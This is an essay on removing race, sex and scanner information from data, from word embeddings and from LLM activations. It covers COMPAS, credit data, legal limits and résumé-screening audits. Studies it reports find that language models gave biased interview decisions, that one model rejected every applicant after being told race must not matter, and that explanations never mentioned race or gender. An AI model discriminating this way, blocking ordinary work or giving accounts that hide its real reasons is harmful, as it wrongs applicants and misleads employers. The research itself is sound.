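The comparison of reconstruction errors doesn't depend on matching scores across sets. ComBat followed by a truncated SVD came close to OG at rank 2, with a Frobenius error of 310.48 against 309.03, but its error was higher at rank 10, at 60.97 against 47.09. ComBat adjusts the data before truncation, which is the better order, but it also rescales the features, and the rescaling moves the data further from the original. PSVA was unstable, with an error at rank 10 that averaged 139 and had a standard deviation of 188 across splits.

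This test was easy for a low-rank method. The paper describes features with random noise, but a rank-10 truncated SVD reproduced the matrix perfectly, so the matrix tested can't have contained any noise.

### Race in the COMPAS data

COMPAS is a commercial risk score from Northpointe. The dataset of the same name comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which collected the criminal histories of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to investigate the score. Aliverti and colleagues trained new models on these histories to predict re-arrest within two years, rather than adjusting Northpointe's score. Roughly 40% of the white defendants and 50% of the others were recorded as re-arrested in that period.

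They added all interactions between the features, for a total of 64 columns, so that OG would make products of features orthogonal to race too. Each of the 50 random splits had 5,090 defendants for training and 1,697 for testing.

| | Logistic regression | Same, after OG | Random forest | Same, after OG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.712 | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.606 |
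| True positive rate | 0.609 | 0.649 | 0.558 | 0.602 |
| True negative rate | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.766 | 0.608 |

For logistic regression, the AUC fell by 0.004, less than its standard deviation across splits. SOG gave the same AUC. The paper concludes that some applications offer an almost "free lunch", because group information can be removed with very little loss of predictive performance. The adjusted model correctly flagged more of the people who were later re-arrested, but it also wrongly flagged more of those who were not. Moving the cut-off could produce a similar trade-off without any adjustment.

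Race adds little to the prediction here, though. With re-arrest rates of 40% and 50%, race alone would predict re-arrest with an AUC of no more than about 0.55, and adding race to the unadjusted logistic regression raised its AUC only from 0.712 to 0.714. Most of what the model uses to rank defendants must therefore vary within the groups, and OG preserves much of that variation. The same projection would lower the AUC more if the gap in re-arrest rates were larger.

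By contrast, the AUC of the random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, fell by 0.07, a third of its advantage over guessing. The paper describes performance as "quite similar" overall and doesn't discuss this drop. Independence from race can't by itself explain it, because Johndrow and Lum also trained a random forest on the Broward County data, and its AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, with nearly identical distributions of predicted risk across races. The comparison is rough because the two studies prepared the data differently. One plausible explanation is that decision trees split features at thresholds, and OG turns counts such as the number of prior offences into blends of many columns, where a useful threshold is harder to find.

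To check whether OG had removed race from the predictions, Aliverti and colleagues plotted the distribution of predicted risk for white and non-white defendants. Without adjustment, white defendants received lower predicted risks whether or not race was among the inputs. After OG or SOG, the curves moved much closer together but did not coincide, as one would expect from a method that equalises only averages. *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* (2024) addresses the remaining gap in the same data by giving defendants unequal weights so that the whole distributions of fitted scores match, or nearly match, across races.

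The plots cover only logistic regression and omit the random forest, the model most able to exploit what a linear method leaves behind. This gap is important because a stated advantage of OG is that someone can release one adjusted dataset without knowing which algorithms others will run on it. The two-group coding is also a limit, because OG equalised averages only between white defendants and everyone else, so the averages for Black, Hispanic and Asian defendants can still differ.

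### Scanners in the Human Connectome data

The brain-scan study used 1,065 adults from the Human Connectome Project. An atlas divides the brain into 68 regions, and the strength of the connection between each pair of regions gives 2,278 features. The models predicted whether a person had tested positive for at least one of five drugs, including cocaine and opiates. $Z$ was the scanner. The study again used 50 random splits, with 798 people for training and 267 for testing.

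Only about 3% of people tested positive, or roughly eight per test set. The models had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.54 before adjustment and 0.51 to 0.57 after, with standard deviations across splits mostly between 0.08 and 0.10. None could reliably tell drug users from anyone else, before or after adjustment. The paper correctly describes performance as "not noticeably worse" on adjusted data, but the unadjusted models were barely better than guessing, so they had little performance to lose.

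Some of the reported rates are also inconsistent. Accuracy is a weighted average of the true positive and true negative rates, and with 3% positives nearly all the weight falls on the negatives. For logistic regression after OG, the preprint lists a true positive rate of 0.55 and a true negative rate of 0.27, which imply an accuracy of

$$0.03\times0.55+0.97\times0.27\approx0.28 .$$

If 0.27 is really the false positive rate, the true negative rate is 0.73, which is consistent with the listed accuracy of 0.72. The same correction works for SOG (0.20 listed, 0.79 accuracy) and roughly for the other two adjusted models, while the unadjusted models need none. The paper therefore probably mislabels these rates. Even with this correction, a cut-off that catches 55% of the positives and wrongly flags 27% of the negatives would normally go with an AUC of around 0.64, but the listed AUC is 0.51.

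The accuracy of the OG model had a standard deviation of 0.32 across splits, compared with 0.06 without adjustment. The cut-off was the share of positives in the training data, about 3%. A model with no signal predicts close to 3% for everybody, so a tiny shift in its predictions can classify most of a test set as positive, or almost none of it.

The better evidence from this study concerns the scanners. Before adjustment, predicted risks were higher on average for people scanned on one of the two machines. After OG the two distributions were more alike, and after SOG they nearly coincided. But the share of positives was about the same on both machines, so removing scanner information was unlikely to hurt prediction. The pneumonia example is harder because equipment and disease were correlated. The paper acknowledges that when similar hospitals use similar machines and treat similar patients,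 removing traces of the machine may also remove useful information about the patients, and the drug-test data can't be used to measure how much.

### Should a risk score be independent of race?

Hardly anyone would defend keeping scanner information for its own sake, but Aliverti and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to removing race. People of colour are more likely to live in conditions that lead to crime, such as poverty, so part of the difference in re-arrest rates may be real. If so, a race-independent score would underestimate the risk of re-arrest for some defendants, even after allowing for bias in who gets arrested.

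They reply that nobody knows how much of the difference comes from policing and how much from behaviour. Given this uncertainty, they find equal treatment of the groups ethically appealing. They add that even with a reliable measure of crime, one might want race-independent predictions to avoid widening existing disparities in incarceration.

Johndrow and Lum put more weight on the measurement problem. They cite estimates that Black and white Americans use drugs at about the same rate, but that police arrest Black users several times as often. They argue for starting from the "null hypothesis" that the groups reoffend at the same rate unless there is good evidence otherwise. This is a reasonable default for drug offences, but still an assumption. Biased policing could account for part of the gap in re-arrests, and both methods remove the differences between groups whatever their cause.

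The conflict with accuracy is partly arithmetic. Suppose two groups have the same distribution of scores, and people with the same score have the same re-arrest rate in both groups. Then the overall re-arrest rates must be equal too. If they are 40% and 50%, one of the two conditions has to fail, a result that *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* states in general form. Johndrow and Lum's random forest shows how the errors move:

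| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, unadjusted | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| False positive rate, adjusted | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Re-arrest rate among those flagged, unadjusted | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Re-arrest rate among those flagged, adjusted | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the model flagged as likely to have one. ProPublica criticised the COMPAS score because this rate was 45% for Black defendants and 24% for white defendants. Northpointe answered that defendants flagged as risky were re-arrested at similar rates whatever their race. The adjustment narrowed the racial gap in false positive rates, which was ProPublica's criterion, but widened the gap in re-arrest rates among flagged defendants, which was Northpointe's.

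Both methods also need the defendant's race to compute a score. If Black defendants have more recorded priors on average, a Black defendant with five priors will count as having fewer than a white defendant with five. This is explicit use of race by the state, which American courts review with great suspicion, though supporters can argue that it corrects for heavier policing.

A simpler way to equalise the outcome would be to flag the same percentage of each group using an unadjusted score. Johndrow and Lum answer that many organisations can use the same adjusted dataset, and that setting percentages by group does not work for a continuous attribute such as parental income, or when combining several attributes leaves too few people in each group.

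Others would leave the prediction unchanged and change the response to it. Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out*, discusses practical and conceptual problems with equalising outputs when offending rates differ, and makes a case for responding to high risk with support. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, object to the habit of using these data as a benchmark without regard for the complexities of criminal justice. Lum, an author of both adjustment methods, is also an author of that paper.

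The dispute affects how to interpret "almost a free lunch". The AUC of 0.708 measures how well the adjusted model predicts re-arrest. If re-arrest is as biased as the authors believe, a small drop in AUC is weak evidence of how well the model predicts crime, and Johndrow and Lum make the same point about their own accuracy figures. If re-arrest is a fair measure, predictions can still get worse for particular groups with little change in overall AUC. In Johndrow and Lum's forest, overall accuracy barely changed while the false positive rate for white defendants rose from 13% to 22%. Aliverti and colleagues report no error rates by race for OG, so the claim holds only for average performance, with a linear model, on data where race added little to begin with.

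## Gender, race and age in representations of income and credit data

In *FairMixRep* (2020), Chakraborty, Verma and colleagues applied OG to features that a neural network had learned, whereas people had defined and measured the features in the criminal records and brain scans. They used two public datasets, Adult and German Credit. Adult has 45,222 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit has 1,000 bank customers, each classed as a good or bad credit risk.

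Both datasets mix numbers, such as weekly working hours, with categories, such as occupation. The two are hard to compare directly because categories like clerk and farmer have no numerical distance between them. FairMixRep first turns both into one list of numbers and then removes the group information from that list.

### Two networks and one projection

An encoder-decoder is a neural network with two parts. The encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, and the decoder predicts a target from that list alone. Training adjusts both parts together, so the list comes to hold the information in the input that helps predict the target.

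FairMixRep trains two of these networks. One predicts a person's categorical columns from the numerical ones, as a series of yes-or-no questions. The other predicts the numerical columns from the categorical ones. Neither network needs income or credit class labels, so several later models could use the same representation.

After training, FairMixRep uses only the encoders and joins their two output lists end to end, which gives 200 numbers per person for Adult and 100 for German Credit. A drawback of this design is that encoding a numerical column unrelated to every category doesn't help the first network with its training task, even if that column predicts income well.

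In the second stage, the OG formula, Chakraborty and colleagues truncated the joined representation to rank 18 for Adult and rank 20 for German Credit, and then residualized it on the sensitive attributes, which were race and sex together for Adult and age for German Credit. They chose the ranks by the share of variation that the layers explained, but did not report the shares. A logistic regression trained on half of the people then predicted the task label for the other half.

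The first stage leaves the sensitive attributes out of the input, but the remaining columns still contain information about sex. In Adult, one of the six remaining categorical columns records the person's relationship to others in the household, with values that include "husband" and "wife". In German Credit, one of the 13 categorical columns combines marital status with sex. FairMixRep keeps that column and removes only age, so its representation for credit decisions can still encode sex.

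### The results before and after projection

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, accuracy | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Adult, AUC | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Adult, disparate impact ratio for gender | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Adult, disparate impact ratio for race | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| German Credit, accuracy | 0.718 | 0.734 |
| German Credit, AUC | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| German Credit, disparate impact ratio for age | 0.71 | 0.91 |

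All three ratios rose above the usual threshold of 0.8. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the accuracy before and after as "almost similar", but this understates the loss on Adult. A model that always predicted a low income would be right for about 75% of the people in Adult, and the lead over that baseline shrank from 10 points to 6.

The paper also reports the statistical parity difference, which for gender in Adult fell from 0.172 to 0.026. Together with the ratio, this is enough to work out the rates themselves. Before the projection, the men's rate was

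$$\frac{0.172}{1-0.3317}\approx0.26 ,$$

and the women's rate was a third of that, about 9%. After the projection, the model predicted a high income for about 18% of men and 15% of women. The true rates are roughly 31% and 11%. The adjusted model therefore reached near-parity by predicting high incomes for too many women and far too few men. Men make up about two thirds of the dataset, so the overall rate of favourable predictions fell from about 20% to 17%. If the model were approving loans, fewer people would get one.

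In the German Credit figures, the positive prediction is almost certainly "bad risk". The same arithmetic implies that, before the projection, the model gave a positive prediction to 21% of one age group and 30% of the other. If "positive" meant "good risk", the model would have classified at most 30% of customers as good risks. Because 70% of the customers in the dataset are good risks, its accuracy could not have exceeded 0.60, but the reported accuracy is 0.718.

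The threshold of 0.8 is meant for favourable outcomes, which here are predictions of good credit. Before the projection, the rates of these predictions were about 79% and 70%, a ratio of 0.89. After it, the ratio was about 0.95. The model therefore already passed the test before the projection, contrary to the claim that the projection helped it pass.

The gain in accuracy on German Credit is not meaningful either. The test half had 500 people, so the rise from 0.718 to 0.734 is 8 more correct predictions, and an accuracy measured on 500 people typically varies by about 0.02 by chance. Both figures are also barely above the 0.70 that a model would get by classifying everyone as a good risk.

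The age groups are also odd, because one contains people aged 25 to 60 and the other contains everyone younger or older. The projection equalises the average representations of these two groups, but customers aged 20 and customers aged 70 can still have very different averages.

### What caused the loss on Adult?

The "before" model used all 200 dimensions, while the "after" model used rank 18 with race and sex projected out. The fall in AUC from 0.91 to 0.84 could therefore come from either the compression or the projection. A third run, with rank 18 and no projection, would have separated the two effects. If that run had an AUC of 0.85, compression would explain most of the loss, and a higher rank might recover it. If it had an AUC of 0.90, most of the loss would come from removing race and sex, and changing the rank would not help much.

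FairMixRep does not report the reconstruction errors from truncation and from projection, which would also have been informative. It has no run that projects first and truncates second, so readers cannot tell how much the published order of the two steps hurt the results.

Chakraborty and colleagues call the final representation independent of the sensitive attributes, but they tested this only through the predictions of a logistic regression and did not train a nonlinear probe to recover race or sex. Some of this information probably remains, since the other features in Adult predict sex so well. This matters because they offer the representation as a general starting point for others to fine-tune on new tasks, and those users may well choose nonlinear models.

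The results also include no measure of variation across training runs. The test half of the Adult dataset has more than 22,000 people, so sampling error is small there. But neural networks start from random weights, so a second training run could produce a different representation with a different trade-off.

### US law on using race, sex and age

As an example of a use, Chakraborty and colleagues describe a bank that opens a branch in a new location and has little data with which to train a loan model. To apply OG there, the bank would need each applicant's race and sex. FairMixRep leaves these attributes out of its first stage to avoid disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of their group. Its second stage then brings them back. (Methods that need group labels only while the projection is being fitted avoid part of this problem.)

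In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. One section of the regulation, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, bars lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law permits or requires it. The section has no exception for correcting a biased model. OG appears to violate this rule because it would adjust features differently for two applicants with identical finances but different races, which could lead to different decisions.

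Most lenders could not collect labels for race or sex, because the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* prohibits them from asking about either, with a few exceptions. Many mortgage and small-business lenders must record this information so that regulators can monitor them. Any lender may also ask for it as part of a self-test, a voluntary study of its own compliance, but may not use the answers to judge creditworthiness.

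The self-test is a narrow exception. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, regulators and applicants generally cannot use the results against a lender that corrects any likely violation. A test qualifies only if it creates new information, for instance when a lender sends in fictitious applicants. Analysis done while underwriting a loan and statistics computed from existing loan files do not qualify. A mortgage lender that uses its monitoring data to check a model for racial gaps therefore produces evidence that regulators and applicants could use against it in court.

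A statistically sound credit scoring system may, however, use age as a predictor, provided that applicants aged 62 or older fare at least as well as younger ones. Adjusting for age is therefore possible in principle, but FairMixRep's groups would be a poor fit because they pool people over 60 with people under 25. The projection makes the same correction for both, so a lender would have to check that it never counts against the older applicants.

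Lenders also have less legal incentive to correct their models than they had when FairMixRep appeared. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", under which a neutral lending criterion could be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group without a sufficient business justification. The 2017 Code of Federal Regulations linked this test to two Supreme Court employment cases, *Griggs v. Duke Power* and *Albemarle Paper v. Moody*. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule removing the test and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate impact liability, according to its page for *12 CFR Part 1002*. Under the new rule, a disparate impact ratio of 0.33 would not by itself violate Regulation B.

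The rule also narrowed the main exception that let lenders take race into account, which covers special-purpose credit programmes for groups that would otherwise struggle to get loans. For-profit lenders may no longer define those groups by race, colour, national origin or sex.

The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but two lawsuits are challenging it. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in May. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will run until January 12, 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on October 29.

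A projection that needs no labels at decision time would avoid the most obvious conflict with Regulation B, but perhaps not every conflict. The revised commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies for protected characteristics and are designed to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. An opponent could argue that a lender who deletes a direction to raise one group's approval rate has created such a criterion. The lender could answer that the deletion removes a proxy instead of creating one, and the text of the regulation does not settle the question.

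Employment law is at least as strict about adjusted scores. Since 1991, section 703(l) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", the practice of reporting each candidate's percentile within their own racial group. Johndrow and Lum's adjustment of criminal records starts from the same kind of within-group percentile. OG changes the inputs rather than the final score, but a hiring test scored on residualized features would still give different results to otherwise identical candidates of different races.

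Unlike ECOA, Title VII explicitly covers disparate impact, so an employer can be liable for a test with unequal results. The employer can also be liable for adjusting the scores by race to equalise them, so changing the test for everyone is safer than correcting each candidate's score.

### EU law on sensitive data for bias correction

In the European Union, the first obstacle is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a European lender needs only an ordinary legal basis to process them for OG, but must qualify for an exception to process an applicant's ethnicity.

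The AI Act provides such a justification. It originally allowed providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The permission covers only "strictly necessary" processing. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for that limit in January 2026, the National Law Review reported.

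Article 4a sets further conditions. The organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. It must restrict and document access to the sensitive data, record why it needed them, and not pass them to anyone else. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

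Systems that score individuals' creditworthiness generally count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The main obligations for these systems now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 4a applies earlier so that developers can begin correcting bias before then, but it covers only the processing of data. Equality law determines whether a lender may then give different scores to applicants who differ only in ethnicity.

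The conditions also favour methods that need sensitive data only temporarily. Residualization needs the ethnicity of every new applicant, so the lender would have to keep collecting it for as long as the model is in use. That is hard to defend as strictly necessary if a projection fitted once on a sample of past applicants would be enough. The lender could delete the ethnicity labels after fitting the projection and checking that it works.

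## Gender and race directions in word embeddings and language models

Before OG, researchers were already using a projection that needs no group labels after fitting, but they applied it to words instead of people. A word embedding gives every word a fixed vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, and the differences between vectors capture relationships between words. For example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

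Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that the same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker". They studied a popular embedding with 300 numbers per word, trained on Google News articles. They worried about software that would use it, and gave the hypothetical example of a search engine ranking the web pages of computer science PhD students. If two pages differ only in the student's name, John's page ranks above Mary's because "John" is closer to computing terms in the embedding.

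### Finding and deleting the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, hard debiasing, first looks for a direction in the 300-dimensional space that represents gender. The difference between "she" and "he" could serve, but individual pairs have quirks ("man", for example, is also a verb and an exclamation). So they took ten pairs, including she/he, daughter/son and Mary/John, subtracted each pair's average from its two words, and ran PCA on the results. One direction explained most of the variation, far more than any single direction does for ten random vectors.

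Let $B$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions found. For gender it has a single column, a unit vector $g$. The second step, neutralising, replaces each word vector $w$ that should have no gender with

$$\frac{w-BB^Tw}{\|w-BB^Tw\|}.$$

The term $BB^Tw$ is the part of $w$ that lies along the gender direction, and the division restores the vector to length one. Words such as "mother" and "queen" are exempt because gender is part of their meaning. The researchers picked 218 exempt words by hand, using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million terms.

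Neutralising is not quite enough. Suppose that vectors have only two coordinates, the first along $g$, and that "babysit" is (0, 1) after neutralising. If "grandmother" is (0.28, 0.96) and "grandfather" is (−0.6, 0.8), "babysit" is still closer to "grandmother", because the two words also differ in the second coordinate. The last step, equalising, removes that difference. For a pair with average $\mu$, let $\nu=\mu-BB^T\mu$ be the part of the average outside the gender direction. Each word $w$ in the pair becomes

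$$\nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;\frac{BB^T(w-\mu)}{\|BB^T(w-\mu)\|}.$$

In the example, the new vectors are about (0.47, 0.88) and (−0.47, 0.88), and "babysit" is equally close to both. Equalising can also erase useful distinctions. "Grandfather" can be a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", but "grandmother" isn't used this way, and the equalised vectors no longer reflect that difference.

Hard debiasing and OG both use a low-rank basis. In hard debiasing, the columns of $B$ span the sensitive attribute, and the method removes that subspace, leaving 299 of the 300 dimensions. OG instead keeps its basis $U_k$, which spans the data. Hard debiasing does not need OG's group labels, only the ten pairs and the list of exempt words. But it guarantees less, because it does not force male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped words to have the same average vector.

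To measure the effect of debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y" and asked ten crowd workers to judge each one. The share of analogies that at least half of the workers called stereotyped fell from 19% before debiasing to 6% afterwards. The debiased embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to ..." with "physician" instead of "nurse". Performance on standard tests barely changed. Accuracy on a set of ordinary analogies stayed at 57.0%, and the score on one test of word similarity fell from 54.5 to 54.1.

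### Recovering a word's gender from its neighbours

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that such methods mostly hide the bias. They excluded explicitly gendered words from the debiased embedding and labelled each remaining word male or female by its position on the gender direction before debiasing. They then tried to recover these labels from the debiased vectors.

In the first test, a standard clustering algorithm sorted the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters without seeing the labels. In the second, a nonlinear classifier learned from 1,000 labelled words and predicted the labels of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right half the time in both tests. Gonen and Goldberg also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had a male or female bias, and correlated the result with the word's original bias.

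| | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Classifier, accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Neighbours and original bias, correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| Same, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 |

A method by Zhao and colleagues trains the embedding to concentrate gender information in one removable coordinate, but it was no better overall at removing that information. Clustering its vectors recovered 85.6% of the gender labels, and the classifier recovered 96.53%.

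A word's neighbours still reveal its gender association after neutralising, because deleting one direction barely changes the distances between words. The similarity of two word vectors is the sum of the products of their coordinates, and the gender direction contributes only one product. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that occupation words had an average absolute component of 0.08 along $g$. For two such words with the same sign, gender contributes 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their similarity, so neutralising lowers a similarity of 0.300 only to about 0.295. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

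If we rotate the axes so that $g$ becomes the first coordinate, neutralising sets that coordinate to zero, apart from the rescaling. Like deleting the sex column from a table of job applicants, this leaves the proxies in place. A stronger linear method would not solve this either. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) applied LEACE, which equalises the group means exactly, to a different embedding, GloVe, and a classifier still identified the gender of the words with 96.3% accuracy.

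One defense of hard debiasing is that it removes the bias it was designed to remove. Bolukbasi and colleagues defined direct bias as a neutral word's component along the gender direction, and Gonen and Goldberg agree that the method offers "a perfect solution" for removing that component. The clustering test is also harsh, because an algorithm that used only topics could separate many of the most biased words, which include "bra" and "breastfeeding" on one side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues aimed to preserve such topical links, including those among fashion words and among football words.

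But this reply doesn't address their other goal, which was to reduce gender associations among the neutral words themselves. They called these associations indirect bias and acknowledged that they had no ground truth for measuring it. Their main evidence was a list of the occupations closest to "softball" as opposed to "football". After debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress" in the top five, but "bookkeeper" stayed.

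How much this matters depends on how the embeddings are used. In analogy completion, the gender direction causes most of the bias. Gonen and Goldberg were more concerned about a classifier trained on biased past hiring decisions. It could favour men by relying on stereotypically male words in a résumé, even if "he" and "she" never appear.

### Language models that screen job applicants

Employers can now have a large language model read résumés and recommend whom to interview. Each layer of such a model computes a new vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) based on the token and the text before it, rather than using one fixed vector per word. Researchers call these computed vectors activations and can edit them while the model is running.

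Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first measured how biased language models are when screening résumés. They gave models 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changing only the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate, yes or no. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on equal treatment. When the prompts contained little other context, the instructions seemed to work, and all four open models tested had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points.

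The gaps grew when the prompt also described a real employer. Adding text from Meta's careers page raised Mistral Small 24B's gap from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps all favoured Black candidates over white ones. The gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's text made little difference. Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. None of the explanations that Karvonen and Marks checked mentioned race or gender.

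Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, got even worse results from prompting two much smaller models. Gemma 2B's racial bias in hiring more than doubled when they told it not to discriminate, and it rejected every applicant when they stressed that race must not matter. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that neither of two mitigation prompts reliably narrowed gender gaps. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that fairness instructions were insufficient to correct five models' bias towards women when assessing Japanese résumés.

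### Editing the activations

Karvonen and Marks found their race and gender directions in a synthetic dataset of short decision scenarios, not in the résumés. For each layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens in the texts about each group, giving $r_+$ and $r_-$. They divided the difference $r_+-r_-$, entry by entry, by the standard deviation of the activations, and scaled the result to length one to get a direction $u$. They then computed the midpoint between the two groups along that direction,

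$$b=\tfrac12\big(u^Tr_++u^Tr_-\big),$$

and replaced every activation $v$ with

$$v'=v-\sum_{d\in\{\text{race, gender}\}}\big(u_d^Tv-b_d\big)u_d .$$

This is direction removal with an offset. At every token and in every layer, it sets the activation's component along each direction to the midpoint between the groups instead of to zero. Setting the component to zero worked for two of the models in early trials but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Like any direction removal, the edit doesn't require knowing anyone's race or sex once the directions are fixed.

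With the edit, the gaps in interview rates were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés that only implied race. They removed the names and added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit shrank this gap too. The colleges also differ in ways other than race, such as prestige, but a direction learned from unrelated texts about race would be unlikely to remove a preference based on those differences.

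The activations may still encode race after the edit. Dividing by the standard deviations generally tilts $u$ away from the difference between the group means, so some of that difference remains. A linear probe might therefore still detect race, even in the texts used to find the direction. Karvonen and Marks say they aimed to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions, not necessarily to erase either concept from the model.

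They measured the side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and with the share of all candidates recommended for interview. The interview figures below are for the prompts with realistic context.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interviewed before | Interviewed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
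| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of general ability was small except in Gemma-3 12B, which also recommended interviews much more often after the edit. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this probably does not explain all of the increase. Raising the less favoured group's interview rate to match the other group's increases the average rate by half the gap between them. Even if the race and gender gaps had both been 12 points, closing them this way would have added about 12 points, not 13.5. An employer using the edited model would need to check how many candidates it recommends as well as which ones.

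The edit also requires access to the model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the four open models. An employer that rents a closed model can use the edit only if the provider offers it.

### Does one direction work everywhere?

Nguyen and Tan are less optimistic about finding a general representation of race. They searched for a subspace where replacing one applicant's component with another's would affect the model's decision in the same way as changing the applicant's name. The best subspace for Gemma 2B had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions. Replacing each applicant's component with the average across races cut the bias by 37% to 57%. A subspace learned on university admissions also helped reduce bias in hiring decisions, but it could fail when the prompt's format changed.

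Karvonen and Marks got better results with a single direction for race, even though their directions came from very different texts. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason. Nguyen and Tan used smaller models, in which the bias often favoured white or Asian applicants. Their search could also overfit to details of one prompt. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and token, which leaves fewer places where information about race can get through.

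### Evidence from 2026

Most follow-up work has tested whether the gaps are real rather than whether the edit removes them. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often. Comparing ten of the models with versions without this training showed that the training had greatly amplified all three effects. An edit that removes only race and gender directions is not designed to correct the disability penalty.

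Other audits found smaller gaps than Karvonen and Marks did. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models. Those released since 2024 had either no significant racial gap or one of at most 3 points in favour of Black candidates, while the older GPT-3.5 favoured white candidates by about 2 points. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used Karvonen and Marks's résumés and found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups, although internal signals that influenced the decisions did differ. Gaps as large as 11 points therefore seem to depend on particular models and prompts.

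The group a model favours can vary. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of a job advert could make open models favour either racial group. In Singapore, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on résumés without names, where hobbies, languages and volunteering still hinted at ethnicity and sex. The models favoured résumés that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men over those that suggested Malay or Indian women. The midpoint edit does not depend on which group a model favours, since it moves both to the same place. But it needs a direction for each distinction that matters, and Karvonen and Marks tested only Black versus white and male versus female.

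A model can make fair decisions and still encode race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. The approval rates matched, but the average difference between the two sets of activations grew from layer to layer. Adding 5 to 40 times that difference to the middle layers reversed nearly all decisions of some kinds. This shows that the direction can control decisions when amplified, but not that an ordinary name has this effect.

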